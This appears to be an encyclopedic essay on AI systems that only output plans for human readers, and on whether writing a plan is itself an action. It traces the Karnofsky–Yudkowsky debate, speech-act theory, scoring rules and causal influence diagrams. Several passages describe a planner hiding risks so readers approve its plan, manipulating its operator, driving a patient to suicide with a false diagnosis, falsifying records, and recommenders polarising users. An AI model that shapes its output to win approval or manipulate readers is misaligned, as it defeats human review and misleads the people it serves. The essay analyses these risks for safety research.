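# Plans written by AI for human readers, and whether outputting a plan is an action

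## Systems that output plans and the people who read them

A plan-only system is an AI system whose sole output is a plan or recommendation for people to read. It does not move money or operate machinery itself, so anything that happens afterwards depends on a decision by the plan's reader, who may be one person or a committee. A decision to go ahead with the plan is called acceptance.

Researchers who worry about AI systems more capable than people have for well over a decade discussed having them write plans for people to read, as a way to get the benefit of machine planning without handing over control. The appeal is that an AI system that acts on its own conclusions can do damage before anyone notices a mistake, whereas a bad plan does nothing if the reader ignores it. An objection about as old as the proposal is that writing the plan is already an action, because the text changes what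 its readers believe and do.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and influential case for such systems in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a very capable AI to pursue goals, so its work centred on how to give an AI the right ones. Karnofsky (2012) replied in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that this view ignored how nearly all existing software works.

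Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can then change the settings to see a different route, or print the route or send it to a phone. Karnofsky saw no reason for such software to trick the driver, because the software as a whole does not work to increase any overarching quantity.

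A tool and an agent can share the same first instruction, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing body of data D. P is what AI researchers call an objective, a measure the system uses to rank its options, where higher scores are better. The agent's second instruction is to execute A, while the tool's is to summarise the calculation in a user-friendly way, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and which other actions also score well on P.

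On paper, a tool and an agent differ by one line of code. A programmer who can isolate the step that scores actions can choose whether the next step carries out the best action or describes it. Karnofsky thought this was true of most software, including Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which could have displayed its top answers with a score for each. Whether it would also hold for a general AI was a matter of intuition, and Karnofsky admitted to not being highly confident about it. That caution looks wise now, because in a large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, a single trained network both scores actions and describes them. Nobody can swap the second step in the way Karnofsky imagined, but a developer can still withhold the means to carry out a plan.

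Some critics had pointed out that scoring options well may require gathering data, which is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports which data and why, and people decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in how it displays its results.

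### Oracles

An older idea in the same literature is the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. An oracle that answers only questions of the form "how should we do this?" is a plan-only system. Bostrom contrasts oracles with genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for the next, and with sovereigns, which act in the world on their own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A genie might also have a preview function that describes what it will do before it does it.

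An oracle could be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, or a goal-directed agent that can act only by answering questions. Karnofsky rejected the agent version, which he described as an AI "trapped in a box" that people hope to control by force. The two may look identical from the outside, since both take in questions and print text, but they differ in the process that selects the text, which a reader can't see.

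Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had earlier argued that the tool version was an illusion. Finding a good answer to a hard question means deciding what to learn and choosing one response from an enormous number of possibilities, and in Yudkowsky's view a system needs goals to do that. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed again to modern software, much of which runs powerful searches and then just displays the result. Both may be partly right. A route planner runs an extensive search for a good route, but that doesn't mean the search accounts for what drivers will do once they see it.

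### Planning as a service

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made a broader version of Karnofsky's complaint in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people have wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. His alternative is a large collection of services that each perform some task and together could do everything a general intelligence might do, including developing new services. A translation service, his model case, could draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, and its job would still end when it finished translating the text.

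Drexler treats planning as one more service and uses engineering design as his example. A conversational layer turns what the client wants into an informal description, and a second layer turns that description into technical specifications. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Designs that survive screening and comparison may then be built. Drexler considers human oversight part of the job, not a brake on it, because the purpose of design is mostly to find out what people want. People's preferences rarely reduce to a single number, so the natural output is a set of options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, from which a person chooses. The set excludes any option that another one matches or beats on every count.

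Later versions spread the work across more systems. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler has some models produce a variety of proposals, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen steps within a budget and a schedule. In travel planning, for example, the proposals are itineraries, and the bounded task at the end is making the reservations. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement, keeps this division and says that the people who choose among plans will have AI advisers to point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

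Only the part of this scheme that proposes plans is a plan-only system. The scheme as a whole acts on the world a good deal, through the systems that carry out the plans. The reader's position is also odder than in Karnofsky's example, because AI systems both write the options and help to judge them.

People might not keep the reader's role. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that AI systems confined to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act and learn from acting. If so, competition will push developers towards agents, however strong the safety case for tools. Drexler's answer depends on how much time there is to decide. In missile defence or high-speed trading, there is no time for a person to read a plan, and the pressure to automate is real. Strategic decisions are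 slower and have higher stakes, and a system that could make an excellent decision could equally suggest excellent options. This seems right for reorganising a hospital, but less obviously so for the hundreds of small choices in a day of programming.

### What a delivered plan contains

Karnofsky's instruction to a tool lists four parts of a delivered plan, which make up most of what a reader gets: the steps, their likely outcomes, other actions that score well, and a user-friendly summary.

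Suppose patients in a hospital's emergency department wait an average of 240 minutes to see a doctor, and the department's director asks a plan-only system how to shorten the wait. The system outputs a plan to put a senior doctor at the entrance to assess people as they arrive, open a fast track for sprains and small cuts, and move two nurses from the night shift to the late afternoon, when the department is busiest.

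The predicted results are a forecast of what would happen if the hospital took those steps. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that the average wait falls by 100 minutes and a 30% chance that it falls by only 20, because the fast track fills up. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability, which here is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 minutes saved. The system also predicts that people who arrive at night will wait about half an hour longer. The director can read the steps and see what they involve, but the numbers are much harder to check without reorganising the department and measuring the waits.

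Two alternatives follow. The hospital could hire four more afternoon nurses, which costs more but is expected to save 60 minutes and leaves the night shift unchanged. Or it could pay a nearby clinic to stay open until midnight, which is expected to save 45 minutes. The hospital could do many other things, but a busy director will probably choose from the options on the page.

Presentation is how the system shows the plan, apart from the steps themselves. It includes the wording, order, emphasis and omissions, as well as the selection of alternatives, which is also part of the plan. One version of the hospital plan could open with the 76 minutes and mention the night shift on page nine, while another could open with the night shift. The steps and forecasts would be the same in both, yet the same director could plausibly accept one version and send back the other.

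The more complicated a plan is, the more its reader depends on how it is presented. In *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, Armstrong points out that an efficient plan for a very large goal would look something like a long list of instructions to run this algorithm, fund that laboratory and email a certain politician, and the reader would have to judge it by its summary. Armstrong concludes that writing an honest and usable summary is nearly the whole problem, and gives the example of a plan to kill everyone under the heading "cure all humans". A commenter objected that this assumes an opaque system, when Karnofsky had in mind one whose reasoning people could inspect. The hospital plan is far from Armstrong's extreme, since the director understands every step. But the director didn't calculate the half hour at night, and would learn of it only by reading about it in the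 plan.

### Plans for approval in current software

Software that writes a plan and waits for approval is now common, especially in programming. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the "plan mode" of Claude Code, an assistant that can read and edit a programmer's files. In this mode the assistant reads the code, runs commands to explore it, and writes a plan. The software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the assistant proceed without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or ask the assistant to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan directly in a text editor.

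Anthropic's training page *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* includes a short sample plan for a web page where customers can check their insurance claims. The plan lists the files that will change, the order of work, and the tests that would show the change works. It also notes one risk, that an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second. Of the four parts, the plan has steps and some predicted results but no alternatives. The page leaves it to the engineer to ask which other options the assistant decided against, so an engineer who doesn't ask won't see them.

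Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe a read-only mode for Google's coding assistant. In this mode, the assistant can search a project and ask the user questions before it proposes a strategy, but the only files it can modify are its own plans. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a "collaborative planning" setting for a system that carries out research tasks. When the setting is on, the system returns a research plan for the user to review, change or approve before the work starts.

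None of these products is strictly a plan-only system, because once the user accepts a plan with one keystroke or a short reply, the system that wrote it carries it out. They resemble Bostrom's genie with a preview more than an oracle. Claude Code may also run exploratory commands during the planning stage, which is the kind of data-gathering that Karnofsky wanted people to approve first. Its default settings lend some support to Gwern's prediction. On several of Anthropic's subscription plans, Claude Code sessions now start in an "auto" mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, and the user has to switch on plan mode.

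The hospital is the simpler case, because people do all the work. The director reads the plan on Monday, and by the end of the month two nurses have new shifts. Patients who come in at night then wait longer than they would have without the plan, although the system itself changed nothing in the building. A system that only outputs plans can therefore still influence the world. Drexler grants that an oracle inevitably affects the world through what its clients do, and looks for safety in how developers optimise the advice. It is still disputed whether a plan-only system would choose its text for the effect on the reader.

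## The argument that outputting a plan is an action

Critics of plan-only systems start from cases like the hospital's night shift, where patients wait longer because of a text. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The text of a plan changes what its readers believe.
2. When readers' beliefs change, so does what they do.
3. An output that changes the world through other people is an action, in the sense that matters for safety.
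4. Therefore, a system that outputs only plans acts on the world.

The claims about belief and behaviour are hard to deny. A hospital asks for a plan because it wants to learn something and then act differently. Some plans change nothing, because the director ignores them or already had the same idea, but the argument requires only that some plans make a difference.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, because "action" has several meanings. People also tend to infer more than the conclusion states, such as that a plan-only system will steer its readers much as an agent steers a robot arm, and that putting a person between the plan and the world therefore gains very little.

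### Choosing an explanation

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) makes an early and detailed case for the objection. It lists four parts of a tool that Karnofsky had named without saying how they would work: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without checking all of them, and a function that explains the result to the user.

The explaining function is harder than it looks. In Yudkowsky's example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue outputs a warning that you must move a pawn or lose the game. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position scored by a formula. Nobody can read that, so a usable explanation has to leave out nearly everything, and something has to determine what stays in.

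The obvious fix is to require that the plan be understandable. Yudkowsky restated this requirement in a form closer to a program, which would model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. He called the candidates "explanation-actions". Such a program does much more than display a result, because it chooses a text by its predicted effect on a person's beliefs.

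The outcome then depends on what the program scores. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The forecast is accurate, so a score for accuracy doesn't rule it out. If the program scores only good results, a false statement that leads the reader to the desired result beats a true one that doesn't. If it scores the reader's happiness, it will favour texts that persuade the reader to take drugs.

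Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain, and left open whether a planning oracle might be the best design. Yudkowsky argued that the danger depends on the rule that picks the suggestion, which the English phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify. Yudkowsky also admitted making little progress on saying precisely what people gain by routing plans through a human.

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a design that has no explanation-actions. The program would compute the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and "print" it in readable form with a fixed algorithm that doesn't try to maximise anything. A second fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would study the output, adjust the program if the policy looked destructive, and carry out the policy by other means if they liked it.

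Yudkowsky thought this was conceivable but hard. A planning method that works nothing like human thought would have to give people instructions they understand, without calculating which sentences they would understand. It would also have to know which effects are worth mentioning, because a system that lists every effect will never finish. Suppose there are two plans for getting your grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know she values the music may not mention it. In the hospital example, it may leave out the longer wait at night for the same reason.

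Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already handles this. Nobody could follow the raw calculations inside Google Maps, yet the route map shows drivers what they need. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good tools for finding out.

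Yudkowsky seems right that something must select what goes into an explanation, and Karnofsky seems right that the selection need not involve predicting the reader. The hospital could require the same form for every plan, with the cost, the staff changes and the expected wait at each hour of the day. The form would miss anything its designers hadn't thought of. But its contents wouldn't depend on the director's likely reaction, so the half hour at night would appear even if it hurt the plan's chances. If a language model wrote the explanation freely, the director's likely reaction could affect what it included.

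### The LessWrong exchange of 2021

The argument came up again in 2021 in the comments on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, a LessWrong post about how Yudkowsky reasons. One commenter found Yudkowsky's case against planning systems shallow. Yudkowsky had written that a hypothetical planner is one line of code away from being dangerous, and is therefore liable to be dangerous in many ways. The commenter compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone. That is true, but someone who knows how a gun works can say which operations are deadly and why.

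Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that separating planning from execution only makes people part of the machinery that executes the plans. If an AI system models people well enough, the commenter argued, giving plans to people is not much different from giving them to robots.

In the sceptic's thought experiment, you ask a system for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. Step one is to manipulate the operator into thinking that paperclips are the best thing ever, and the plan includes the argument to use. You stop reading and don't carry out the plan.

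The defender thought no competent system would behave this way. If the manipulation works on someone who reads it in the plan, that reader won't stop reading. If reading it spoils it, a competent system would predict the failure and output a different plan. The only exceptions would be systems that are terrible at modelling people but good at planning for a world that people run, and the defender considered these barely possible.

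The part of the argument about spoiled manipulation assumes the point in dispute. A system could predict that the operator will stop reading and still output the plan, unless that prediction lowers the plan's score. The sceptic made this reply, and pointed out that "plans which lead to lots of paperclips if implemented" and plans that lead to lots of paperclips if shown to people meet different criteria. The difference can be stated exactly, and a system could search by either criterion. The case where the manipulation works is harder to dismiss, because the plan contains the manipulative argument. The operator undergoes the plan's first step by reading it, before deciding anything, even if the system ranked its plans only by what would happen if someone carried them out.

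The defender then argued that outputting a plan "is in itself an action that affects the world", and that a hostile superintelligence that could only output plans would still win. The sceptic granted that outputting a plan may technically be an action. But a system that is superintelligent in the sense of searching large spaces quickly, they said, might not evaluate its output as an action with effects. The sceptic also thought it anthropomorphic to assume that such a search must shift the reader towards some real-world objective.

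The defender's last argument is better, because it describes a process. The defender argued that people who notice manipulative plans will take "some corrective action" to stop the system from producing more, and that the plans they see from then on will be ones they tolerate. The two criteria would therefore differ only for a short time after someone builds the system. The sceptic did not see why. Whether the argument works depends largely on what the correction is. If the operator throws the plan away and asks for another, the same system writes the next one. If a developer trains the system on operators' verdicts, those verdicts shape later plans, and an operator who misses a subtle manipulation rewards it.

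*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, another forum post, makes a related argument about which plans would be most common in a list of all possible plans. It takes little information to specify the single-minded pursuit of a goal and a great deal to specify human values, so few of the plans would respect those values. An honest oracle asked for a cure for cancer might therefore output a plan that works by having some agent acquire power in an unfriendly way. If this is right, it's an excellent reason to read plans carefully before following them. But the argument concerns what happens when people carry out a plan, and would hold even if displaying the plan had no effect on anyone.

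### Three senses of "action"

The sceptic and the defender could both be right, because they used "action" differently. In the loosest sense (effect), an action is an event with effects, as when acid acts on metal. In a narrower sense (selection), it is an output that some process selected because of its predicted effects, such as a move that a chess program picks by calculating what is likely to follow. In law and ethics, an action is usually a deed that someone answers for by giving reasons, taking blame or paying damages (deed).

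Suppose a thermometer on a hospital ward shows 39 °C, and a nurse gives the patient a drug to lower the fever. The reading has an effect, because the nurse would not have given the drug without it. It involves no selection, because the patient's temperature determines the number, and nothing in the device compares what the nurse would do at 39 °C with what the nurse would do at 37 °C. The manufacturer may have chosen large digits to help nurses, but that choice doesn't affect the number. The reading is also not the thermometer's action. If it is wrong, the manufacturer or the hospital is responsible.

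Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, and thousands of people take umbrellas. If the number comes from a model of the atmosphere, its effect on viewers played no part in producing it. But if the broadcaster notices that viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, and tells the forecaster to say 80%, the broadcaster has selected that number for its effect on viewers. The forecaster is responsible for the forecast in both cases, so an output can be someone's action even if nobody selected it for its effects.

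An analyst might publish a warning that a bank will fail by Friday, and depositors might then withdraw so much money that the bank runs out of cash and fails on Thursday. The analyst may have read the accounts and reported an honest conclusion, or may have bet on a fall in the bank's share price and written the warning to start a panic. The warning and the withdrawals could be identical in both cases, but only the analyst with the bet selected the words to cause the withdrawals. A simple program that prints a warning whenever a bank's cash falls below some threshold could do as much damage without selecting anything. So neither the wording of a text nor the size of its effects shows whether anyone selected it for those effects.

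The opposite case is a plan that nobody reads. The hospital's system predicts that the director will approve the plan if it opens with the 76 minutes and doesn't mention the night shift until page nine, so it arranges the text that way. The director then changes jobs and nobody opens the file. The plan has almost no effect because it changes no reader's beliefs, but the system still selected the text for the effect it predicted. Whether this is an action depends on whether there is anyone to answer for it. A human consultant who hid the night shift on purpose would have to explain that choice, even if nobody had opened the report. When a program does this, the explanation has to come from the people who built or installed it.

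### From effects to selection

The argument's first two premises establish only that plans have effects. The third premise treats an output with effects as an action "in the sense that matters for safety". But safety researchers worry about agents mainly because of how agents select actions. An agent compares its options by their consequences and finds the ones that work, which may include options that nobody thought to forbid.

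The third premise is true if "action" means having an effect, but then the conclusion is mild, because a plan-only system acts only as a thermometer does. If "action" means selection, the premise is false, since a thermometer changes the world through a nurse without selecting anything. The argument seems persuasive because it's easy to accept the premise with effects in mind and then take the conclusion to be about selection. The defender in the 2021 exchange made this shift, from "affects the world" to the claim that a system that only writes plans would still win.

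A plan can do harm even if the system did not select it to win the reader's approval. A thermometer that reads two degrees low can kill a patient, and a hospital plan with a careless forecast can lengthen the waits it was supposed to shorten. But the reader is more likely to catch this kind of error. A thermometer's fault does not depend on whether the nurse is likely to notice it, and a second thermometer will usually expose it. When a system selects a text so that the reader will approve it, the selection tends to remove the flaws the reader would notice and leave the others. A hospital director's approval of a plan selected this way is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is good.

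The argument can be repaired by replacing its third premise with the claim that the system's process for producing text favours texts with certain predicted effects on readers. It then follows that the system acts on the world through its readers in the sense that worries safety researchers. The new premise may well be true of only some systems. Anyone who uses the argument has to look at how a particular system produces its text, because the definition of "action" doesn't determine whether the premise is true of that system.

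Yudkowsky's point about explanations supports part of this argument. An explanation of a difficult plan probably has to suit its reader, and a system that fits the text to the reader selects it for its effect on the reader's beliefs. The system need not also select the text for its effect on the reader's decision. A physics teacher can choose examples that pupils will understand without trying to influence which of them become physicists. The two effects are easy to confuse, because a director who clearly understands the 76 minutes is more likely to approve the plan. One test is whether the system would explain the longer wait at night just as clearly.

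The sceptic is right that a system could output a plan without selecting it for its effects, and this possibility makes the original argument invalid, but it doesn't show that any existing system works this way. A developer who wants to rely on a system working this way would need evidence that it does.

### Austin on doing things with words

Philosophers of language have their own reasons to regard an utterance as an action. J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), separated what a person says, what the person does in saying it, and what the person brings about by saying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, Austin called the utterance of a meaningful sentence a locutionary act. The sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, each a different illocutionary act. If the listener feels alarmed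 and buys a clock, that is a perlocutionary effect. Urging is an illocutionary act and persuading is a perlocutionary one. You can urge someone by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but you can't persuade them by saying "I hereby persuade you".

The hospital plan describes a new rota, and that description is the locution. In describing the rota, the plan may recommend it, and by recommending it, may persuade the director. The same words could also serve as an order, or as one option among several.

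A plan is an unusual mix of description and instruction. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists may be the same. But if a list doesn't match what is in the cart, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. A plan's steps are like the shopping list, and its forecasts are like the detective's list, except that they describe events that haven't happened yet. If the hospital never moves the two nurses, it has departed from the plan, but that doesn't make the plan false. If it does move them and patients wait just as long, the forecast was wrong.

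It's much less clear whether a program without intentions can perform any of these acts. An utterance may not require understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* counts repeating overheard words from a language the speaker doesn't know as an utterance. But the same note defines an utterance as something an agent produces. That definition can't show that a plan-only system is an agent, because it applies to the system's output only if the system is already an agent.

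Illocutionary acts have a stricter requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties them to speaker meaning, philosopher Paul Grice's notion, which involves an intention to communicate. You mean something by looking at your watch if you do it to hint that the party is over, but not if you do it to find out the time. Someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep hasn't promised anything, and someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room hasn't asserted anything, even if it happens to be raining. On this view, a program that has no intentions isn't recommending anything, even if it prints a perfectly worded recommendation.

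Austin's own account makes it easier to count outputting a plan as an action, because it rests on accepted procedures in which certain people utter certain words in certain circumstances. A hospital could adopt a rule that whatever the program prints counts as a recommendation to the director. But the speaker also needs the right standing. A passer-by who announces a new name for a ship hasn't named it, and the hospital's rule would have to give the program a standing that programs don't normally have. John Searle, a student of Austin's, considered the case of a dog that asks to go outside, apparently without any such procedure. His example suggests that some of these acts may not need a procedure, though the dog presumably does want to go out.

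Words can have perlocutionary effects, meaning effects on their audience, even if whatever produced them had no aim. Someone who mumbles about a fire while asleep can cause people to leave a dormitory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the characteristic aim of a speech act with the function of a wing, which is to help with flight even though some winged animals can't fly. Similarly, the general function of recommendations is to get people to do things, whatever produced a particular one. A language model trained on human recommendations could reproduce their persuasive form without any aim of its own.

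A person can recommend the plan even if the program can't recommend anything. A manager who forwards it to the director with the words "we should do this" performs an ordinary illocutionary act and can be asked to defend it. The manager can also retract the recommendation if the forecast for the night shift turns out to be wrong, although the two nurses may already have changed their hours by then.

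## Choosing a plan for its effect when followed or when shown

The sceptic in the 2021 exchange distinguished between searching for plans that work if people carry them out and searching for plans that work if people see them. Each search needs a rule for scoring plans, and both rules are short.

Let U be a number that measures how good an outcome is, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability, like the 76 minutes in the hospital plan. The value if followed of a plan p is

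E[U | do(carry out p)]

The formula gives the expected result of carrying out the plan, however likely anyone is to do so. The word "do" is notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and it means that someone sets a variable directly. Hospitals with a fast track may have short waits only because well-run hospitals tend to open fast tracks. The formula gives the result to expect if this hospital opened one.

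The value if shown belongs to a text, not a plan. It adds up the results of everything the reader might do after reading the text:

sum over a of P(a | text) × E[U | do(a)]

Here a is a response to the text, such as following the plan, refusing it or following half of it, and P(a | text) is the chance of that response.

Suppose an AI system has found two plans, and a plan is worth 0 if the reader refuses it. Plan A is worth 100 if followed, but only 20% of readers follow it after reading about its risks. Plan B is worth 60, and 90% of readers follow it. If the system left out the risks, 95% would follow plan A. Its value of 100 already accounts for the risks, so it is the same whether or not the system mentions them.

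| Text | Value if followed | Readers who follow it | Value if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with its risks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Plan B | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Plan A, risks left out | 100 | 95% | 95 |

Plan A has a higher value if followed than plan B. The version of A with the omission has the highest value if shown, although nobody told the system to hide anything. If the hospital required full descriptions, B would have the highest value if shown. Choosing B then seems sensible, because a good plan that people follow does more good than a better one they refuse. A system that ignores its readers and candidly recommends A gives up 34 points.

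By the system's own measure, U, the omission even helps the readers, since 95 is more than 54. But U may be wrong. If it leaves out something the readers care about, and plan A is really worth −50 to them, the candid description leaves them 10 worse off on average, because four in five refuse, while the trimmed one leaves them 47.5 worse off. The omission removes most of the protection that their refusals gave them against a mistake in U.

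Value if followed gives no reason to be candid either. It depends only on a plan's steps, so both descriptions of A score 100 and something else has to decide between them. That could be a standard form, habits a language model picked up in training, or value if shown. A system that picks its plan by value if followed and its wording by value if shown will choose A and leave out the risks, the same result as using value if shown alone. A developer who promises that a system ranks plans by their results if followed hasn't said how the system chooses its wording.

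### The false diagnosis

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky quoted Viliam_Bur's example of a patient driven to suicide by a hopeless diagnosis. The example is a good test of what U covers. If U counts only the disease and the cost of treating it, the diagnosis gets a perfect score on value if shown, even if the disease was treatable. It scores badly on value if followed, because it contains no steps, and a patient who follows it by doing nothing stays ill.

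Under value if followed, the same U gives a top score to a plan whose only step is suicide, because suicide costs nothing and always gets rid of the disease. But the system has to print this step, and nearly any patient would see what was wrong with it and refuse. Under value if shown, the same bad objective produces a text that looks like an ordinary diagnosis. Value if followed therefore tends to keep the harm visible in the plan, provided that the description is complete, though it doesn't fix the objective.

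Adding a term for the patient's survival to U would deal with this case, but each added term guards only against a failure that somebody has thought of.

U also has to measure the right part of the world. When Karnofsky suggested a fixed "printing" step, he used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as the planner. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's formula scores only the agent's own sensory input, and that making it aim at something outside that input, even in a very simple simulated universe, was an unsolved problem. A hospital planner built this way would rank plans by the waiting times that later arrived in its data feed, so a plan to falsify the records could score as well as a plan to shorten the waits. The director would probably notice that step too, if the written plan included it.

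### Good reasons to predict the reader

Designers of ordinary decision software have their own reasons to care about what readers will do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, start from the fact that people often override such software. In one field experiment they cite, merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, and profitability fell by almost 6%. Their model has an adherence level θ (theta), which is 1 if the person always follows the software and 0 if the person always sticks to their usual practice. What the person does is a mixture:

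actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

The software then searches for the recommendation that makes this mixture work best. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if it instead assumes people always follow its recommendation, even rare departures can lead to far worse results than either the recommended policy or the usual one.

Patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. Suppose a two-stage treatment is worth 100 if the patient completes both stages and nothing otherwise, while a single injection is worth 60. If the patient follows each instruction half the time, the two-stage treatment is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 on average and the injection 0.5 × 60 = 30. A doctor who knows this should probably recommend the injection.

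This is a prediction about the reader, but it gives no reason to leave anything out, because θ is a fixed number that no wording can raise. The software adapts to people's behaviour without trying to change it, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that greater adherence is not their aim in itself. In one extension, θ depends on the recommended action, which could favour plan B over plan A. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an option to say nothing, so that the software learns to give advice only when it matters most. There is a reason to leave out A's risks only when acceptance depends on the text and the system also chooses the text.

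Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, chose the confidence displayed with advice for its effect on people's answers. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. They then saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, with a stated confidence level, and could revise their answers, which they did about half the time. The researchers trained a model on thousands of these responses to predict how a person would react, and used it to find the stated confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. Their formula could raise the displayed confidence but could not change which answer the advice favoured. One setting would never display less than 73% confidence, even when the advice was little better than chance.

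The distorted confidence improved people's final answers, but Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. The benefit also depended on having the correct answers, which the researchers used to tune the display. Nobody has the correct answers for a hospital reorganisation, so a system that overstates its confidence in a plan could just as easily lead people to accept a mistake.

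### Causal influence diagrams

A diagram can show whether an objective rewards influence over a reader. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node is something the system chooses, and a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximise. The remaining nodes stand for other features of the situation. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one thing influences another.

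For a system that maximises value if shown, the diagram is a single chain from the text to the reader's beliefs, then to the reader's decision, to what happens in the hospital, and finally to utility. The system can therefore raise its score by changing what the reader believes or decides.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. A system has an incentive to control the reader's response if its expected utility would change when the reader responded to the best available text as if they had read a different one, with the text itself unchanged. In the example, the best text is the trimmed description of A, which scores 95. If readers responded to it as they would to the candid description, only 20% would follow it and the score would fall to 20, so the incentive exists. If the text is scored on value if followed, the score is 100 with either response.

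They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a node exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that node to utility. Whether the incentive is present also depends on the numbers. If every text had the same chance of acceptance, the path through the reader would still be there, but the swap would change nothing. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of what causes what.

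A system that maximises value if followed scores each plan by the utility that would result at the hospital if someone carried it out. A real director still reads the plan and changes their mind because of it, but that change doesn't affect the score, so the system has no incentive to choose a plan for its influence on the director.

The paper's own example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system can increase its reward by changing the opinions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation by Evans and a co-researcher in which a recommender learned to do this. Its early recommendations polarised users, and its later ones catered to the polarised users with more consistent success. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by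 a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the real user's opinions would not increase the reward.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), applies the method to systems that answer questions. Its diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, and another from the state of the world to a reward for being correct. This path exists even though the system's only goal is accuracy. A plan's forecasts could therefore introduce an incentive even if the steps were chosen in a way that avoided it.

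A diagram of a system's incentives also needs to show the conditions it was trained under. Developers often freeze a system after training, so nothing rewards it any more, but it still behaves much as training shaped it to. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the case of a system trained on examples whose correct answers don't depend on its output. Once people start using it, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even when they do. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) similarly separates the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises from the true one. The hospital's director is on the path from text to outcome whatever the developer does, but the system's incentive depends on whether anyone like the director was on that path during training.

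### Removing the reader from the score

If a plan has some of its effect through readers' reactions, a developer can try to leave those reactions out of the calculation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this for "delicate state", meaning anything that is hard to write a good objective for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The system scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action.

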